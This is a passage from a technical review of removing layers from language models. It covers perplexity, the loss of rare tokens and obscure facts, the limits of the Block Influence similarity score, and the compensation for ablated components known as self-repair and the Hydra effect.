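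On questions that required calculation, ranking the versions by perplexity put one out of place. It had a perplexity of 7.49 and lost 5.5 points, while another with a perplexity of 7.62 lost only 1.7. The two pruned versions had the worst perplexities, 9.57 and 18.17, and also did worst on both kinds of task. So perplexity identified the badly damaged models and misordered only lightly damaged ones. But it didn't show which kind of task suffered more. The worst version lost 18.9 points on classification and 40.8 on numerical questions.

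Ye and colleagues then changed only the text used to decide which weights to remove. For that worst version, replacing Wikipedia articles with examples of financial tasks recovered 8.1 of the 40.8 points, without retraining. Switching to C4 brought no consistent gain. Which weights looked removable therefore depended on the data here too, although this experiment removed individual weights, not layers.

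### What perplexity is good for

Perplexity is still one of the best ways to detect that a deleted layer was doing something, because it changes continuously and can show damage even when no answer changes. In the healed models of Gromov and colleagues, loss rose smoothly as more layers were removed, even over the range where MMLU accuracy stayed flat.

Perplexity is also easy to measure, because ordinary text needs no answer key and every token provides a measurement. Su's team scored about 53,000 models with layers removed on just 16 passages of 256 tokens. In 13 of 17 settings, the best set of layers on those passages was also the best on 16 new passages. With 64 passages, agreement reached 100% for the two models they checked. Their accuracy figures used 5,000 questions per model and still had a standard error of about 0.7 points.

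*POP* (2026) uses perplexity alongside task scores to check that a pruned model's predictions stay close to the original's. KL divergence is better suited to this, because a model could become more confident about some tokens and less confident about others, so that its predictions change a lot while its perplexity stays the same.

If removing a layer clearly raises perplexity on ordinary text, the layer's output was neither near zero nor unused, whatever happens to the MMLU score. Unchanged perplexity is less informative, because the layer may be idle, or it may matter for a few tokens in that text or for a kind of text that the experimenters didn't try.

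## Are rare words and little-known facts lost first?

A model can almost completely lose the ability to predict a few tokens while its perplexity hardly changes. Suppose that removing a layer raises the loss on one token in every 1,000 by 5 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The model now gives each of those tokens about 148 times less probability than before (e^5), so it will hardly ever write them. But the average loss rises by only 5/1,000, or 0.005 nats, and perplexity rises by 0.5%, say from 7.00 to 7.035, which few experimenters would notice.

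Rare words and little-known facts are the obvious candidates for this kind of hidden damage, because each makes up so little of any text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar effect in training. Pinto and colleagues found that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, disproportionately harms rare tokens, and that the average training loss doesn't show this harm.

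Models also know obscure facts less well to begin with. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends strongly on how many training documents mention the things the question is about. Neither this finding nor the arithmetic shows that removing layers first erases whatever a model learned from the fewest examples. The arithmetic shows only that an average could hide such a loss.

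### Rare words surface late

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) gives one reason to suspect the deep layers in particular. It uses a probe called the tuned lens to track how predictions form from layer to layer in four open models.

The tuned lens computes logits after any layer, not just the last:

logits(l) = W · norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

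Here h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, and norm and W are the model's usual rescaling before the last step and its final matrix. The only new parts are a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l) for each layer. They are trained to make the early predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible, measured by KL divergence.

The team sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia:

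| Tokens, by frequency | Share of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| The 10 commonest | 23–25% |
| The next 90 | 16–20% |
| The next 900 | 16–21% |
| All the others | 35–40% |

They then gave the models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and recorded the top prediction after every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, more than 75% of the predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up about 10% of the early predictions and roughly 40% of the final ones.

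Words such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives got there closer to layer 20. Answers to factual questions also came late. In Pythia, single-token answers appeared at around layer 15, and the first token of three-token answers appeared at around layer 27.

The lens might itself favour common tokens, since they appear most often in its training data. To test this, the team trained a version in which the most common token received 1,000 times fewer updates. That token still dominated the early predictions.

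This study mainly probes intact models rather than removing layers. The closest it comes to removal is reading an answer from a middle layer, which is much like deleting every later layer and repairing the model with one linear map. At layer 10, this reading matched the model's final choice almost twice as often for punctuation and words like "the" as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. A model cut off at that depth would therefore lose its rarer words first. But layer-removal experiments usually take out a block of layers and keep the later ones, which may still be able to produce the rare words.

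The lens also shows only when a prediction becomes readable, not which layers the model needs to make it. According to Gupta and colleagues, the early guesses are common tokens because those are the best guesses when the model has little information about the context. If that is right, damage to any layer, early or late, that makes the model's predictions less certain could push them towards common words.

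In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) silenced single neurons rather than whole layers. They fixed each neuron at its average value, working in the last layer's MLP in several GPT-2 and Pythia models. About 1% of the neurons had an unusually large influence on the loss for rare tokens, and no such group stood out for common tokens. However, the researchers measured the absolute size of the change in loss, so a neuron that made rare tokens harder to predict would count as much as one that helped. The neurons were also in the last layer, which most layer-removal methods keep.

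### Facts, recited text and word frequency

The idea that facts go first is older than the well-known layer-removal papers. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, set individual weights to zero in four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They looked for the point at which average accuracy had fallen by 5% of its original value:

| What the model has to do | Share of weights removed at that point |
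|---|---|
| Recall a fact from memory (closed-book) | 30–40% |
| Answer with a helpful passage in the prompt (open-book) | 50–60% |
| Follow a passage that contradicts the real fact | 70% |

The last task is the clearest test of reading, because a model that relied on memory would get it wrong. Models lost closed-book recall well before they lost either kind of reading, and Jaiswal and colleagues found the same order of loss with the LLM-KICK benchmark.

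Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared intact models of different sizes. Going from a 30-billion-parameter OPT model to the 13-billion one reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while even the 6.7-billion one stayed within 5% of the 30-billion model's accuracy on open-book questions. So recall may suffer because a model has fewer parameters, regardless of which ones are missing. The team suggests that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas a small number may be enough to use information in the prompt.

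There is some sign of the same contrast when whole layers are removed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* describes deleting single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and testing the model on science questions with and without supporting evidence. The evidence made the model more robust to losing a layer, mostly in the middle and deep layers.

Jin and colleagues did not sort their questions by how well known the answers were, however, so their finding that models lose facts before reading ability does not show that models lose obscure facts before famous ones.

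A more striking example of hidden loss comes from attention heads. In October 2026, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, reported that GPT-2-XL got better at predicting Wikipedia text after losing 729 of its 1,200 heads, yet could no longer recite most of the training text it had memorised. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given its first k tokens, continued with the next k exactly, always taking the top token. Here are the results for k = 32:

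| GPT-2-XL | WikiText perplexity | Texts recited |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| 729 selected heads removed | 9.16 | 473 |
| 729 random heads removed (average of five tries) | 146.82 | 330 |

They selected the heads by giving each one an on/off switch and training only the switches, with the rest of the model frozen. The training favoured switching heads off but penalised any rise in the loss on WikiText above its original level.

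The random control shows that the selection protected perplexity, but not that the selected heads held the memorised text, since removing random heads cut recitation even further. A model with a perplexity of 147 can hardly recite anything. In Pythia-2.8B, where random removal did less damage, the results were mixed. At k = 32, the model recited 2,875 of 20,000 texts after losing the selected heads and 4,326 after losing random ones, but at k = 50 the two counts were nearly equal. Exact recitation seems fragile whichever heads are removed.

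Some of the improvement in perplexity probably comes from adapting the model to Wikipedia. The two researchers tuned the selection on one part of WikiText and measured perplexity on another part, which had different texts but the same style and subject matter. Setting 1,200 switches this way is a light form of training, so the improvement isn't evidence that the heads were redundant for other text.

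When they tuned the selection on LAMBADA instead, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they removed 558 heads. Accuracy on LAMBADA stayed at about 61%, and the number of recited texts fell to 1,133. (The paper prints identical recitation counts for random removal of 729 and of 558 heads in GPT-2-XL, so the second set is probably a copying error.)

Counting exact copies also makes small changes look large, because a recited text counts only if all 32 tokens are right. GPT-2-XL kept 8.5% of its recitations. If each token matched independently, a 92.6% chance of getting each one right would produce that result (0.926^32 ≈ 0.085), so the model could have gone wrong on only about one token in 14. The count also could not rise, because the list contained only texts that the intact model recited.

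Verbatim recall is a poor measure of factual knowledge. A model may no longer reproduce the exact wording of an encyclopedia entry about Lisbon but still identify Lisbon as the capital of Portugal. The text a model reproduces isn't necessarily rare either. Removing duplicates from the training data is a standard way to reduce verbatim recall, which suggests that models often reproduce text that appeared many times in that data.

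The experiment also left every MLP in place, and MLPs seem to matter more for facts. When Jin and colleagues removed 60% of the MLP weights from LLaMA-13B, closed-book accuracy fell by 14% more than when they removed 60% of the attention weights. (MLPs hold more of the model's weights, so this was also the bigger cut.)

The way loss is measured can easily produce a "rare words first" result, as an earlier study of word frequency shows. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) pruned the weights of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, then trained a small classifier to identify each word's part of speech from the model's vectors. The classifier lost more accuracy on words that were rarer in RoBERTa's training text.

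But words that are rare in one collection of text tend to be rare in others, so the classifier had also seen few examples of them. When the team separated the two kinds of rarity, accuracy on words that were rare in RoBERTa's training data but common in the classifier's stayed almost steady until 40% of the weights were removed. Accuracy fell sooner on words that were common in RoBERTa's training data but rare in the classifier's.

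Much of the apparent effect therefore came from the classifier, which could compensate for damage to words it had seen often. The evidence is imperfect because the first group had only 66 words, and because words that were rare in both collections did worst when 70% of the weights were removed.

Results differ for other kinds of rarity. Pruning may do more harm to languages with less training text. When Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B, Swahili suffered more than English. Rare categories don't seem to suffer more than common ones. *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) compared pruned and unpruned versions of BERT, an older model, on tasks such as sorting documents by subject. The two versions disagreed about documents from both common and rare categories. The texts they disagreed about contained a greater number of difficult words, but those texts were also longer,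 which may explain the difference.

### Removing whole layers

There is little direct evidence from layer-removal experiments. Only one published study seems to have removed whole layers and compared the effect on well-known and little-known facts, and none seems to have compared the effect on common and rare tokens.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026), the one study on this question, tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It removed 5% to 25% of the layers without retraining, choosing them either by Block Influence or by a second score that favours layers near the middle. For comparison, it also pruned weights and stored weights with fewer bits.

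Wu and colleagues' main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced it. The model must write each answer from memory. Wu and colleagues sorted the questions by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets and divided them into three equal groups.

The intact Llama scored about 30 points higher on the best-known third of subjects than on the other two thirds. Accuracy usually remained higher on the best-known third after compression, but it fell by a larger share there, the opposite of what we would see if rare facts were lost first. When the team used Block Influence to remove 5% of Llama's layers (one or two of 32), the model lost 19.1% of its correct answers about the least-known subjects and 38% to 40% of those about the others. The gap in the share of accuracy kept was widest with 10% to 15%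 of the layers removed, at 42 to 53 points depending on the model.

On PopQA, the least-known third of facts kept a larger share of its accuracy than the best-known third in 104 of the 105 combinations of model and compression setting that the study covered.

The pattern was weaker on a second test, Head-to-Tail. The least-known group kept a larger share of its accuracy than the best-known group in 82 of the 105 combinations. But when the team counted only the correct answers a model lost, and ignored any it gained, the best-known group did worse in just 48 combinations, close to half. Some of the apparent advantage of obscure facts on this test must therefore come from questions that only the compressed models got right.

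Lucky guesses could explain part of the PopQA result too. Someone who has never heard of a politician may still get their occupation right by saying "politician". Suppose that 10% of the questions in each group are guessable in this way, that these answers survive layer removal, and that removal destroys half of the model's real knowledge in both groups:

| Invented example | Best-known third | Least-known third |
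|---|---|---|
| Correct before removal | 46% | 16% |
| Of which guessable | 10% | 10% |
| Correct after removal | 28% | 13% |
| Share of accuracy kept | 61% | 81% |

Real knowledge of famous and obscure facts has fallen by the same proportion, but the obscure facts appear to have survived better. This makes it hard to conclude that models forget famous facts first. The study is still evidence against the claim that they forget obscure facts first, because a strong tendency to do so should have shown up somewhere in the PopQA results.

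In this study, the loss must have risen on many tokens, including common ones, rather than on only a few as in the averaging example. Removing 5% of Llama's layers by Block Influence raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.13 to 9.89, an increase in average loss of about 0.33 nats. If one token in 1,000 accounted for all of that, the loss on each of those tokens would have to rise by about 328 nats, which is absurdly large. The loss may still have risen more on rare tokens than on common ones, but perplexity can't show whether it did.

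The missing experiment would take little compute. A team could run a model with and without some of its layers on the same text, group the tokens by their frequency in the training data, and compare how much the loss rises in each group. Pythia would suit this well because its training data is public.

Some models also lose much more factual recall than others. With 5% to 20% of the layers removed by the second score, Qwen lost 21% to 24% of the PopQA answers it had originally got right, while Llama lost 43% to 79%. Like other counts of changed answers, these figures need a baseline, because storing Llama's weights in 4 bits made it lose 22% of its correct answers without removing any layers.

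### Knowledge tests that hold up

Other evidence suggests that layer removal does not mainly destroy knowledge. The best-known example is the MMLU plateau that Gromov and colleagues found.

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* reports a similar pattern when single layers are removed from LLaMA-3.1-8B. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell substantially only when an early layer was missing. On a test in which the model has to find the value that goes with a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered the score by up to 80 points, while removing any later layer left it nearly perfect. An older and weaker model, LLaMA-1 7B, also lost accuracy without certain middle layers, such as the eighth and tenth, so this ability isn't located in the same layers in every model.

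MMLU scores do fall when a different kind of cut does the damage. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) reports what happened when its author or authors narrowed the MLPs in Llama-3.2-3B but kept every layer. MMLU dropped from 56.1% to 25.9%, which is almost chance. The steady scores after layer removal are therefore not simply a sign that MMLU misses all damage. They suggest that the removed deep layers are not where models keep most of what the test asks about. (Some of the drop may again come from losing the link between answers and letters.)

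Removing more than a quarter of Llama-2's layers can have little effect on its MMLU score, while removing one or two layers from Llama-3.1 makes it lose 35% of its correct PopQA answers. The models and questions differ, and MMLU lists answer options while PopQA does not. Both results could hold for the same facts if removing layers makes the model rank correct answers lower without erasing them, as Wen and colleagues found with weight pruning.

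An average MMLU score can't show what happens to the most obscure facts, because it doesn't group questions by how often their answers appear in training data. If a model lost only the facts needed for the 1% of questions with the rarest answers, its score would fall by less than a point.

The contrast between MMLU and GSM8K, which led Gromov and colleagues to link deep layers with reasoning, depends partly on which layers are removed. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports the same contrast when layers are chosen by cosine similarity. When layers were instead chosen by their measured effect on accuracy, HellaSwag scores stayed high after several were removed, and GSM8K scores barely fell after two were removed. Some of the harm to reasoning may therefore come from using cosine similarity, which can select layers the model needs.

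## Does a layer that barely changes its input do little?

Layer-removal studies often choose which layers to remove by how little they change the direction of the residual stream, as Gromov and colleagues and Men and colleagues did. *ShortGPT*'s version of this method remains a standard baseline, for example in *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a study of models that control robots. The method is limited because the effect of a small change depends on how later layers process it.

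### What the similarity score measures

The similarity score of layer l, which *ShortGPT* calls Block Influence, is:

score(l) = 1 − average of cos(x(l), x(l+1))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, and the average runs over the tokens in a sample of text.

If the residual stream has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the new length is √(100² + 5²), or about 100.12, and the stream has turned by less than three degrees. The cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is 100/100.12, or about 0.9988, so the score is about 0.00125.

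For small additions, the score is roughly half the square of the addition's relative length, which makes them look smaller still:

| Length added at right angles to a stream of length 100 | Cosine similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.9988 | 0.00125 |
| 20 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| 40 | 0.928 | 0.072 |

A cosine similarity of 0.93 therefore leaves room for an addition about 40% as long as the stream itself.

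Suppose a later MLP responds only to the direction in which the layer added its 5. The MLP raises the logit for "Paris" by 4 when the 5 is present and does nothing otherwise. Deleting the layer then makes "Paris" about 55 times (e^4) less probable relative to every other token, even though the layer's score was only 0.00125. The residual stream has 768 dimensions even in GPT-2 small, so a later layer can easily depend on a direction that accounts for very little of the vector's length.

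The score also ignores changes in length. A layer that doubled the stream's length without changing its direction would score 0. Later layers normalise their input, so the next layer would add the same vector as before, but that vector would be half as large relative to the stream.

### Small pushes with large effects

In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) measured how much the direction of a small change matters in GPT-2 small. Quemy took the vector after the last layer, pushed it in different directions by 5% of its typical length, and recorded how far the next-token predictions moved:

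| Direction of the push | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The eight directions that affect predictions most | 6.0 |
| Eight random directions | 0.56 |
| The eight directions in which the vectors vary most | 0.12 |

For a vector of typical length, none of these pushes could produce a similarity score above about 0.00125, yet their effects differ by a factor of 50. A divergence of 6.0 is very large, since a model certain of the next token would have to cut that token's probability to about 1 in 400 to reach it.

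A layer can also change its input a lot with little effect on the output. Two directions accounted for 90% of the variation in these vectors but had almost no influence on the predictions. A layer that mostly moved the stream along these directions could get a high similarity score without contributing much. Quemy found this extreme concentration after the last layer in GPT-2 and in the middle of the Qwen models, but nowhere in Pythia-70m.

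Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, also found that GPT-2 needs more than the directions with the most variation. When layers 3 to 8 kept only the eight directions that held about 95% of the variation, perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. But Salfati also found that small amounts of noise had roughly the same effect in every direction when averaged over tokens. That seems to conflict with Quemy's result, although Quemy used larger pushes and looked for the most sensitive directions.

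Another of Quemy's experiments gives some evidence that later layers amplify small changes, which the pushes don't show because they came after the last layer. Quemy kept only 64 of the 768 dimensions after layer 6 and ran the remaining layers normally. Keeping the directions that most affect the logits when read straight from layer 6 gave a perplexity of 264, worse than the 130 from keeping the directions with the most variation. Quemy attributes the difference to layers 7 to 11 amplifying directions that the final matrix alone would ignore.

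Later layers can also shrink a change. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes adding a vector to the residual stream and following its effect through the model. The disturbed stream gradually returned to nearly its original direction, and its component along the added vector decayed exponentially. So small changes don't always grow. But an added vector may differ from anything the model's own layers produce, so the experiment doesn't show that later layers would shrink a signal they had learned to use.

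### The theorem

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza et al., ICLR 2026) proves that an essential layer can have an arbitrarily low similarity score. For any score above zero and any set of distinct labelled texts, there is a transformer that labels every text correctly, has exactly that score at its lowest-scoring layer, and gets every label wrong if that layer is deleted.

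A model with three layers and three numbers in its residual stream can illustrate the idea. It answers A if the first number is larger than the second, and B otherwise. In this example, the right answer is A.

| Step | Residual stream | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
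| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to itself, and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The full model answers A. Without layer 2, the first number stays at 0, so layer 3 has nothing to multiply. The stream ends at (0, 1, 0) and the model answers B. Replacing 100 with a large enough number makes layer 2's score as low as one likes.

The score fails here for two reasons. Layer 3 amplifies a small change, which the team calls a snowball effect. Layers 1 and 3 also make large changes to the third number, which the output ignores, so they score far higher than layer 2. The full proof gives each possible label its own coordinates, so the construction works for any set of labels.

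The team set these weights by hand and switched attention off, so we can't infer from the theorem how often training produces such a layer. The theorem does show that no similarity threshold is safe for every transformer, but the score could still be a decent guide in practice, depending on how trained models behave.

### How well the score predicts damage

In OLMo, an open model with 32 layers, layer 16 has a very low similarity score, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues measure losses as a share of the points above chance, so on a four-option test a 66% loss would be a fall from, say, 65% to 38.6%. On the harder part of ARC, the science test, removing this one layer lowered OLMo's accuracy to chance.

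To see whether layer 16 was a fluke, the team removed each of the 28 middle layers in OLMo, Mistral and Pythia, one at a time, and compared the similarity scores with the changes in accuracy. The correlations were −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo, where −1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They are negative because removing layers with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more. Squared, the correlations show that the score accounted for about 21% of the variation in accuracy changes in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

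This comparison somewhat understates how well the score predicts a layer's importance. The team left out the first two and last two layers, and including them would probably have strengthened the correlations because they are easy to recognise as important. The team also pooled ten datasets, although a layer's similarity score hardly changes between datasets while its contribution to accuracy can change a lot. Removing OLMo's layer 14, for example, reduced accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and 1% on a programming one, and a score that stays the same across tasks can't predict both results.

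The team also ranked the layers by importance under each measure. The similarity score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but this count includes layers that were only one place out. A random ordering of 28 layers would misplace 96.4% of them on average, so almost any imperfect measure would do badly on this test. Many layers also have nearly the same effect on accuracy, so their exact order is partly noise. The more informative figure is 53.6%, the share of cases in which the team judged the error to be substantial.

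Garcia compared the similarity score with the increase in perplexity from removing a layer, and found rank correlations of 0.61 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.35 in Qwen3-8B. These figures come from small samples of text, but they suggest that the score helps predict this increase, and does so better in some models than in others.

### Better than random, but not reliably

Similarity is a weak guide to which layers can be removed, but it can still be better than choosing at random. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) compared the two methods in vision models. Similarity-guided removal did better in 37 of 46 comparisons, by 5.3 points on average. It helped most in models whose layers had widely varying similarity scores. In DINOv2, every layer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, so the score barely distinguished between layers.

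Hinostroza and colleagues report a similar advantage in a language model. They removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B without healing, and the model averaged 59.5% on eight multiple-choice tests when they chose layers by similarity score and about 37.5% when they chose them at random. The true gap is probably smaller, because the published WinoGrande average for random removal is 44.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests an averaging error.

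But removing layers by similarity score can work well for several layers and then fail abruptly. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on Llama-3.1-8B. The model kept 84% of its average score on eight tests with six layers removed, and 59% with eight removed. Llama-2-7B did not show this abrupt drop.

SimDiff suggests that the score fails partly because it ignores the size of a layer's addition. Its method combines the score with a measure of that size, and it kept 78% with eight layers removed. This result only weakly supports the explanation, because the method also chooses how to weight the two measures by testing the perplexity of pruned models, which gives it information about the output that the similarity score lacks.

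On Llama-3.1-8B, Garcia found that choosing layers by Block Influence did worse than choosing them at random. Removing the three lowest-scoring layers (2, 3 and 5) raised perplexity by 489.5%, compared with 40.4% for three random ones. Su and colleagues also report using Block Influence on this model, but their scores selected deep layers, and removing them barely changed MMLU accuracy. The choice of text or some detail of the calculation may explain why the two studies selected different layers.

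### Ranking layers by the accuracy they provide

Hinostroza and colleagues propose removing each layer and measuring the drop in accuracy directly. Removing a quarter of Llama-3-8B took an average of 4.6 hours with their method and under nine minutes with the similarity score, which helps explain the score's popularity.

With layers chosen this way, Llama-3-8B still scored above 75% on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers, compared with 78.9% when intact. This considerably weakens the claim that reasoning needs nearly all of a model's layers. The evidence against it is weaker for written mathematics, where scores held up for only two removals.

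Only part of the improvement on HellaSwag comes from replacing the similarity score. Gromov and colleagues removed a single run of neighbouring layers, while Hinostroza's team could remove layers from anywhere and re-ranked the rest after each removal. When Hinostroza's team used the similarity score in this way, accuracy on HellaSwag fell less abruptly. With a quarter of the layers removed, it was 71.5% using the accuracy ranking and 69.5% using the similarity score. The difference was much larger on MMLU, at 63.0% against 44.1%.

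A ranking by accuracy also misses any effect that its test can't detect. Most of the team's tests use likelihood scoring, which misses any effect that is the same for every option. The choice of test also affects how well the cut model does on other tests. When the team ranked layers by accuracy on PIQA, the everyday-tasks test, the cut model scored 79.1% on PIQA, close to its original 81.3%, but only 27.8% on MMLU. When they ranked layers by how often the model predicted the last token of web texts from C4, the cut model averaged 50.2% on the eight tests, compared with 59.7% when they used the similarity score on the same texts.

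This also affects how to read the misranking figures, in which accuracy serves as the true measure of a layer's importance. If a layer did useful work that the tests missed, the similarity score would be counted as wrong for ranking that layer highly.

Retraining the cut models, known as healing, makes the two ways of choosing layers even harder to compare. After the team retrained the models on each test's own training questions, the two methods scored almost the same with a quarter of the layers removed, 60.5% and 59.6% on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With half the layers removed, the choice mattered again, and the scores were 42.2% and 31.2%.

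### Changing the layers and watching the output

Garcia's interchange test is another method that needs no labeled answers. It swaps the positions of two layers and measures the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions. If the divergence is small, neither layer depends much on whether the other has already run, and Garcia treats one of them as a candidate for removal. This rule is plausible but can fail, because two layers could work independently and both be essential.

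For comparison, Garcia used Block Influence and another measure of similarity called centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA asks whether tokens with similar vectors at one layer also have similar vectors at another. Here is how much perplexity rose in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers:

| How Garcia chose the layers | One removed | Three removed | Five removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange test | 2.5% | 15.3% | 55.1% |
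| Interchange test, layers 15–21 only | | 10.2% | 45.4% |
| Block Influence | 2.5% | 20.3% | 259.8% |
| Block Influence, with the layers spread out | | | 60.6% |
| CKA | 9.6% | 24.3% | |

CKA selected layer 7, and removing it worsened performance by 9.6%. The interchange test and Block Influence both selected layer 17, whose removal worsened performance by only 2.5%. This result is therefore evidence against CKA but not against Block Influence, the similarity score that most layer-removal studies use.

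Block Influence fell behind when Garcia removed more layers. Most of its failure at five layers seems to come from the combination removed, which included layers 7, 8 and 11. Requiring the five layers to be at least five places apart cut the damage from 259.8% to 60.6%, close to the basic interchange result. A score that rates each layer separately can't show that two layers are harmful to remove together.

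Testing the output doesn't guarantee a good choice of layer to remove either. Garcia also tried a replacement test, which overwrites one layer with a copy of another. Removing layer 32, the layer chosen using this test, raised perplexity by 11.2%, more than removing the layer chosen using CKA.

These measures are all averages, so they can miss rare but large effects. In GPT-2 Medium, the replacement test for layers 4 and 6 gave a mean KL divergence of 0.042 over 100 prompts, but a maximum of 1.00, about 24 times as large. For the most interchangeable pair in that model, the maximum was about seven times the mean, a gap Garcia attributes to prompts with unusual tokens. Ranking pairs by their maximum gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their mean, so the mean was adequate for choosing between pairs, though it was a poor guide to how badly a swap could affect a particular prompt.

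The similarity score has the same weakness. If a layer turned the vector of one token in 1,000 by 90 degrees and left the rest alone, it would score 0.001, lower than the layer in the first example, but it might still be essential for that one token.

A layer that barely changes its input can still matter for some tasks. In Qwen3-8B, layer 17 changed its input least, and both Block Influence and the interchange test rated it the safest layer to remove. Removing it barely raised perplexity, and WinoGrande accuracy went from 62.8% to 63.0%. But on LAMBADA, where the model has to produce the exact last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 49.6%, a loss of about a quarter of the model's correct answers. Garcia used 500 questions for each test, far too many for chance to explain a drop that large.

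## Can other layers hide the loss of a removed one?

Removing layer 17 of Qwen3-8B barely changed the model's perplexity, perhaps because later layers changed what they added to the residual stream. A deletion experiment measures the model only after any such adjustment, so a small change in perplexity can mean either that the layer contributed little or that other layers made up for its removal.

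### Direct and total effect

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of a given token through the residual stream. The final vector is a sum of contributions, so an experimenter can calculate each component's share of a logit if the final rescaling of the vector stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the component and lets the outputs of all later components change in response.

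If no later component used its output, the two would match, and ablating a component that adds 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5. Self-repair is the difference between them:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Ablating the head removes about 0.5 of direct effect, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rest of the model made up 60% of the loss.

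The measure works best for late layers. An early layer may add almost nothing to the logit directly but supply information that later layers need. If its direct effect is 0.1 and removing it lowers the logit by 2, the formula gives −1.9, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. If another layer replaced the missing information, the logit would hardly change and the formula would give about 0 despite the repair.

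### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared the two effects in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Their 1,209 prompts were factual statements from the Counterfact dataset, cut off before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated the attention or MLP part of one layer at a time, using resample ablation with 15 other prompts. Before and after each ablation, they recorded how much every part added to the logit of the model's top token.

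For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should normally be at least as large, because ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, the team ablated the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 then added much more to the top token's logit. Other attention parts hardly changed, and late MLPs lowered that logit less than before. The team named the later attention part's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

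To see how general this was, the team added up the changes in direct effect across all later parts and compared the total with the ablated part's original contribution. At layer 23, the attention part's original contribution explained 92% of the variation in compensation from prompt to prompt. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it repaired. For every attention part past layer 13, the compensation grew by less than one unit for each unit lost. The team estimates that the middle layers, where the response was strongest, recovered about 70% of the lost logit. A part that added 1.0 to the logit would then appear to add only 0.3 in an ablation experiment.

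Attention contributed more to the compensation after early ablations, while at layer 23 nearly all of it came from late MLPs reducing their suppression. The 92% figure therefore mostly reflects weaker suppression by MLPs rather than another layer taking over the removed layer's role.

Chinchilla compensated for removed layers even though it was trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't require dropout. An earlier explanation was that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backup parts.

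### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, and ablating an entire attention sublayer is a large change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on ordinary training text, in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B (using a million tokens for Pythia-1B). Each head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

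When many of the attention heads in later layers were removed, the rest of the model made up for some of the loss on average, but rarely all of it. This self-repair varied widely between tokens. On some there was almost none, while on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect on a token hardly predicted how much the logit would change when the head was removed.

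No standard correction can recover a component's original contribution from an ablation result. For example, multiplying every measured loss by three because the rest of the model repairs about 70% of the damage would be badly wrong for most tokens.

Self-repair also appeared for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This was surprising because that model runs the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after those heads.

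### Repair without any other component changing

Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by S, a number proportional to the vector's length. Write r for the final vector and w for the direction that raises the logit of the correct token:

logit = (w · r) / S

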